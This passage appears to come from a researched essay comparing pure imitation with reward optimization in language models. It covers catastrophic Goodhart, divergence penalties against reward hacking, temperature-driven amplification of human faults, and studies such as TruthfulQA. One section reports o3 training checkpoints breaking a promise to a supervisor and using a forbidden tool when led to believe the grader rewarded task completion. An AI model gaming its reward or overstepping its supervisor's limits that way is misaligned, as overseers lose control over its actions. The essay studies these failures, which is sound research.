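In the last row, the average score is 11 times the anchor's, although 9,999 answers in 10,000 follow the same distribution as before, apart from a negligible cutoff at the top. If the true value has a light tail, it ends up no higher than it was under the anchor. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though their theorem shows only that the optimization fails to raise the true value, not that it does great harm.

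They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit. The errors of the clerk's grader are bounded and therefore light-tailed, but they are not independent of quality, which is why the weakest penalty gave the worst outcome.

To see whether a real reward model could be exploited this way, Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that a 7-billion-parameter reward model would overrate. A policy that produced their best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the anchor, Llama 2-chat, and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search therefore found no sign of the problem in this model, though a stronger search might find worse strings. Even with heavy tails, training might not find the low-KL policies in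 the theorem, and developers can rule them out by capping the reward.

### Other penalties

One response is to replace KL with χ² divergence, which is about 100,000 when an action's probability rises from one in a billion to 1%. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes χ² for learning from preferences, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply it to reward hacking in general. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy, and prove that

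true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

with each gain measured in standard deviations under the base policy.

The correlation for the clerk's answers is about 0.40. For the clone that weights answers by their scores and fabricates 1.3% of the time, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.16 points, and the actual gain is 0.30. For a policy that samples from the top 10% of answers, the formula allows a loss of up to 3.6 points, and the actual loss is 1.98. So the formula can identify a safe amount of optimization if the correlation is known.

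Laidlaw and colleagues penalize changes in which situations the policy reaches as well as changes in how it acts in each one. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions but left patients with dangerous glucose levels. Penalizing the KL divergence of actions gave a true reward of about −73,400, no better than the base policy's −72,600, while a χ² penalty on situations and actions together gave −47,600. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, measuring distance by actions alone is equivalent to measuring it by situations and actions together, and the χ² penalty gave only a slightly higher reward than the KL penalty, 16.94 compared with 16.81. These figures use the penalty strength that gave each method its highest true reward, which developers usually can't measure.

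*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL at order 1. At infinite order, it is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the optimizer raises any output's probability above the imitator's. For a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting Rényi divergence of any order above 1 also limits the average score. In the paper's experiments, using higher orders kept the proxy closer to the true reward than using KL did.

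But a stricter measure of divergence doesn't correct flaws in the imitator. In the example of the millionth conversation, the reward-seeking policy makes no sequence of actions more than 2^20 times as likely as the imitator does, so its Rényi divergence from the imitator is at most 14 nats at every order.

Ackermann and colleagues penalize the size of the reward's gradient instead of anchoring the policy to an imitator. This steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where errors are more likely. In their tests, it worked better than a KL penalty and stopped a small model from fooling the language model that judged its math answers. They do not show that it keeps a policy out of broad regions where the reward is wrong, and the method loses whatever protection imitation offered.

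### What changes without the reward

Reinforcement learning can also make a model more responsive to its beliefs about what earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of the model on invented documents. In some, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in others the reverse was true. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for its task. A late-stage model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early-stage model, the figures were 40% and 24%. The study covered one run of one model family, tested mostly on short coding tasks, and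 did not compare training with and without a KL penalty.

A pure imitator has no reward to pursue, so most of this section's evidence doesn't count against it. Cohen and colleagues say that strange, simple behaviors are fairly unlikely when someone samples directly from the imitator. If Mixtral gives a silent conversation a probability of 1 in 22,026, sampling produces about 45 in a million conversations, but an optimizer allowed a KL divergence of 10 nats from Mixtral can produce one every time.

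But the person's own rate may be zero. An imitator that is appropriately uncertain about what someone would do in a new situation will sometimes do things that person never would, even with no reward involved. At a support desk, 45 silent conversations in a million are a nuisance. But if a single action could be catastrophic and the imitator acts millions of times, the same uncertainty is a reason for it to request help instead of sampling an action.

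## Whether imitators reproduce human faults or enlarge them

Log loss is lowest when the probability a model gives each action matches how often people take it, so a pure imitator should show each human fault as often as people do. If 60% of people repeat a certain myth when asked about it, a faithful clone that samples from its predictions also repeats it 60% of the time. Few studies meet all three requirements for a fair test, which are a model with no reinforcement learning, plain sampling, and a count of how often people commit the same fault.

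Faults can become more common in an imitator even without a reward. Causes include repeated filtering, the sampling rule, information that the model lacks, and prompts that resemble careless work. Hallucination also adds falsehoods that no person told.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

Temperature sharpens or flattens a model's predicted probabilities before sampling. At temperature T, the system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If 60% of people repeat a myth and 40% don't, a model that has learned those frequencies exactly will repeat it 0.6²/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 69%, of the time at T = 0.5. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely option, is the limit as T approaches zero.

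Here is how often a perfect clone commits a fault when there are only two possible answers.

| Rate among people (and at T = 1) | T = 2 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 99% | 100% |
| 60% | 55% | 69% | 100% |
| 40% | 45% | 31% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% | 0.01% | 0% |

Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes the faults of the majority more frequent and those of the minority less frequent. A temperature above 1 does the opposite, and can make a rare fault many times as common.

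When a question has more than two possible answers, the clone can enlarge a fault that only a minority of people have. Suppose 40% of people answer a question with the same false proverb, and the other 60% answer correctly in six different ways, each used by 10%. If the clone samples from these seven answers at T = 0.5, it gives the proverb 0.16/0.22, or 73%, of the time. With greedy decoding, it gives the proverb every time.

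A fault that is rare overall can be the most common response to a particular kind of question. If the support clerk fabricates 1% of answers on every subject, greedy decoding removes all the fabrications. But suppose the clerk fabricates only about discontinued products, which make up 1.25% of questions, and does so 80% of the time. Greedy decoding then produces a fabrication for every question about those products, and the overall rate rises from 1% to 1.25%.

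Lowering the temperature is a form of optimization, with popularity as the proxy. For a single choice, p^(1/T) equals p × e^((1/T − 1) ln p). This has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, p × e^(reward/β), so setting T to 0.5 gives the same policy as training with ln p as the reward and β = 1. A company that lowers the temperature is therefore no longer running a pure imitator, even if it does no further training.

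In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (2026), Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi write that language models tend to replicate the most recurrent patterns of word use in their training data. This description fits sampling at low temperatures better than plain sampling, because a faithful sampler also replicates uncommon patterns, at the rate they occur in the data.

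### When the model can't tell cases apart

A model that can't distinguish two kinds of case, like the clone without access to the delivery times, has to predict the overall mix of responses. Sampling from that mix preserves how often each response occurs but gives many responses to the wrong cases, while greedy decoding gives the most common response every time.

Researchers who study image recognition call the resulting increase bias amplification. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) defines this as the difference between the bias in a model's predictions and the bias in its training data, and credits the term to Zhao and colleagues. Their paper, *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), reports that structured prediction models such as conditional random fields, which predict several related labels together (for example, an activity and who is doing it), amplify gender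 bias in their training data. It also proposes constraints on the predictions as a whole to reduce the effect.

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created a bias whose size they could control. They divided images of objects into two classes and inverted some of the images. Inversion was unrelated to what an image showed, but they could make it more common in one class. They then trained networks with log loss and no reward, and counted only each network's top choice.

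Suppose 80% of inverted images are negative. A network that can detect inversion but can't recognize the objects should give "negative" a probability of 80% for every inverted image. If it always outputs the most probable label, it will label 100% of inverted images "negative", which amplifies the bias. If it sampled labels according to their probabilities instead, it would output "negative" 80% of the time and add no bias, but its error rate on inverted images would rise from 20% to 32%.

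The experiments broadly fit this account. Networks consistently amplified the bias when inversion was partly related to class, but not when the two were unrelated. Small networks amplified it strongly, probably because they relied on inversion, which is easy to detect. Amplification was weaker in medium-sized networks and rose again in larger ones. Hall and colleagues suspect that the larger networks used inversion to become more confident in their predictions. When inversion was easier to recognize than class, amplification was also severe early in training.

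These networks were imitators, trained only to predict the labels, but the study scored them under the equivalent of greedy decoding. The results show that bias can grow without any reward. The study didn't test whether sampling from the same networks would have kept the bias at its original level.

### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (*TruthfulQA*, 2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They tested several language models, including four sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model trained only to predict text. The models answered by greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and people judged whether the answers were true and informative. An answer such as "I have no comment" counted as true but usually not as informative.

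| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

Larger models gave more false answers, and Lin and colleagues suggest this was because they had learned human text better, including its myths. For example, the largest GPT-3 answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative.

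The result is less alarming given the last column, which shows that larger models did not give fewer answers that were both true and informative. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of true but uninformative answers fell from about 23% to 2%, and false answers replaced them.

The choice of questions also put the largest model at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions by testing candidates on that model and dropping those it consistently got right. On the other 380, the average truth score fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter one, then rose slightly to 0.28 for the largest. But the selection can't explain the whole trend. A separate family of models that was not used in the selection also became less truthful with size. And when Lin and colleagues changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger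 models did better.

Greedy decoding wasn't the main cause either, because larger GPT-3 models also did worse when they sampled at temperature 1.

This is good evidence that imitators copy human falsehoods, and that better imitators may copy more of them. It doesn't show that imitators repeat falsehoods more often than their training text does, because nobody measured how often each myth appears in that text. The human comparison was one person with internet access, who gave true answers 94% of the time. That person was probably more careful than the people who wrote the web pages GPT-3 learned from.

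Other developers soon reported improvements. InstructGPT was more truthful than the original GPT-3, but OpenAI had fine-tuned it on human preferences, so its score is not a test of the claim about pure imitation. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, is more relevant because its developers filtered its pretraining text more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. In a multiple-choice version of the test, the largest Gopher, InstructGPT and Anthropic models were more truthful than somewhat smaller ones. Anthropic's model improved because its developers had trained a prompt into it. Without that training, truthfulness again declined with size.

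### Prompts that resemble careless work

A prompt is evidence about which kind of writer a model should imitate, just as one wrong answer suggests a careless clerk. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes pretrained models as mixtures of speakers. The probability of a reply is the average of the probabilities that each speaker would give it, weighted by how likely that speaker is in the context.

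Suppose careless writers wrote 10% of a model's training text and got 40% of facts wrong, while careful writers wrote the rest and got 2% wrong. The overall error rate is 5.8%. Now suppose spelling mistakes appear in 30% of careless texts and 3% of careful ones. If a prompt contains spelling mistakes, the chance that its writer is careless rises from 10% to 53%, so a perfect imitator continuing that prompt gets 22% of facts wrong.

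That is the correct rate for text with spelling mistakes, so the imitator has predicted accurately. But if most users type carelessly, they will get far more errors than the training text contains on average, even though their spelling is unrelated to how accurate an answer they want.

Lin and colleagues found that the introduction placed before the questions greatly affected how often the largest GPT-3 gave true answers. It did so 20.4% of the time with the standard introduction, 12.5% with one that included sample answers from a conspiracy theorist, and 58.1% with one about a professor who checks every claim and declines to answer when unsure. Much of the improvement with the professor introduction came from declining to answer, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

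### Moral dilemmas

People often judge a harmful action more severely than a failure to act that does the same harm, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several chatbots with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the chatbots usually endorsed doing nothing and showed a stronger omission bias than the participants did.

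The four chatbots also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Answering "no" both to "Should I leave the meeting to help my roommate?" and to "Should I stay in the meeting instead of helping?" gives opposite advice. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in dilemmas adapted from an online forum, the wording changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the chatbots' answers by between 9.8 and 33.7 points.

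The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. All had further training to behave as assistants, so these comparisons don't test pure imitation. The last of the four studies comes closer by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chat version, and Centaur, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*). The chat version showed a strong omission bias and a strong bias toward answering "no", but the pretrained model and Centaur did not.

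This supports the defenders of imitation, since the two versions that had learned only to predict people did not enlarge the bias. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and it can't show which training method caused the problem because the chat version's training combined several. Omission bias is also common in people, so if the pretrained model had none, it was an inaccurate copy, even if it was a better adviser.

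### How closely models match human responses

Recent studies have compared pretrained models with versions of the same models trained further to follow instructions or satisfy human judges. In most of these studies, the pretrained models resemble people more closely.

Kang and colleagues had seven such pairs of models write one person's next message in conversations from five collections. To a perfect imitator, human messages should be about as predictable as its own, because both come from the same distribution. This was nearly true for the pretrained models, but to the tuned models, their own messages were much more predictable than human ones. Kang and colleagues also used MAUVE, a score that is close to 1 when two sets of texts cover the same range of content in the same proportions. Pretrained models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three of the collections, and tuned models scored substantially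 lower.

In one test, Kang and colleagues counted how many preferences speakers mentioned per message while planning a trip. People with a list of private preferences averaged 0.9, pretrained models playing the same role averaged 0.9 to 1.2, and tuned models averaged 2.8 to 6.6. When the other speaker only asked how they were, the person and the pretrained model said they were well, while the tuned model asked for places with outdoor seating. The researchers note that tuned models reuse the wording of the list, which makes their preferences easier to count and inflates their figures.

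Overall similarity is weak evidence about rare faults, because a fault could rise from 1% of messages to 3% with almost no effect on a score like MAUVE. Kang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that pretrained models reproduce many typical human errors, usually at a lower rate than people do. They suggest that the models were trained on too much text to imitate ignorance well. They also mention that the models exaggerate the correlations between simulated people's traits in personality questionnaires, compared with real people's, perhaps because training text contains few examples of people describing several of their traits at once.

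*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) used 120 pairs of models, each with one pretrained and one tuned model, to predict 10,050 decisions that people made in games with repeated rounds, such as bargaining. The pretrained model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But the tuned model did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games with a single round, and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues think that tuning moves models toward behavior people approve of, which predicts simple choices well but predicts poorly once players start to bluff and retaliate.

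Their score was the correlation between a model's predicted probabilities and people's choices, which can't detect exaggeration. If people accept three offers 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, and a model predicts 10%, 50% and 90%, its predictions correlate perfectly with those rates.

*SimBench* (2025) used total variation distance, which detects exaggeration. Pretrained models were generally more accurate than tuned models on questions that divided people, and less accurate on questions where people agreed. We would expect this if tuning acts like a lower temperature. A model that always gives the most common answer is off by only 5 percentage points when people split 95 to 5, but by 50 points when they split evenly.

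Setting the temperature to 1 doesn't undo the narrowing effect of tuning. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked tuned models open survey questions 200 times each at temperature 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to a question about occupation had an entropy of 0.73 nats, equivalent to about two equally common jobs. The tuned Llama-3.1-8B reached 3.82 nats, equivalent to about 46, so the narrowing differs greatly between models. Rewording the question at random raised Qwen's figure to 1.91 nats, but changing the spacing and punctuation hardly raised it.

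### Chess models that beat the players they copied

Choosing the most common answer can also remove faults. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the moves in human chess games on the website Lichess. They trained each model only on games by players up to a certain rating, without a reward. At a temperature of 0.001, where a model almost always picks the move it gives the highest probability, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500.

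This works when players make different mistakes. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and 10% choose each of six bad moves. A perfect clone finds the best move 73% of the time at T = 0.5, and always finds it with greedy decoding. The numbers are the same as in the false proverb example, but here the most common answer is the good one.

Zhang and colleagues compare low-temperature sampling to a majority vote. They prove that plain sampling cannot beat the best expert if every expert is equally likely to have supplied each example, because the model's average reward then equals the average of the experts' rewards. They say this might change if experts supplied examples in different proportions for different inputs. For instance, if one clerk answered only billing questions and another only delivery questions, a clone trained on both could do better across the two subjects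 than either clerk, even without lowering the temperature.

For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the near-greedy setting raised the share of moves that matched a chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The average chance of winning after a move rose by about 2 percentage points, but in some positions it rose by more than 5. Much of the improvement seems to come from avoiding a few serious blunders.

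The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves, and suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like a noisy version of one rated 2000. If stronger players share more of their mistakes, a vote can't remove those shared mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also say that their results offer no evidence that models find solutions human experts couldn't.

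These chess models are trained to imitate people, but their moves are not sampled to match how often people play them. In their case, popularity is a good proxy for quality. It is a bad proxy on the subjects TruthfulQA covers, because many people repeat the same myth in the same words.

### Which faults grow and which shrink

When a model is trained only to predict people, how strongly it shows a human fault depends on how many people share that fault and how the model chooses its answers.

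| Kind of fault | Sampling at temperature 1 | Low temperature or greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| The commonest response in its situation | Copied at the human rate | Enlarged, up to 100% |
| Many different errors, each less common than the right answer | Copied at the human rate | Reduced, down to zero |
| Depends on something the model can't detect | Overall rate copied, but in the wrong cases | Enlarged if it is the commonest response overall, otherwise reduced |
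| More common in careless text | Enlarged if users' prompts look more careless than the training text | Enlarged if the prompt makes it the commonest response, otherwise reduced |

A temperature above 1 generally makes rare faults more common. The entries for temperature 1 apply to an accurate model, and an inaccurate one may produce a fault more or less often than people do.
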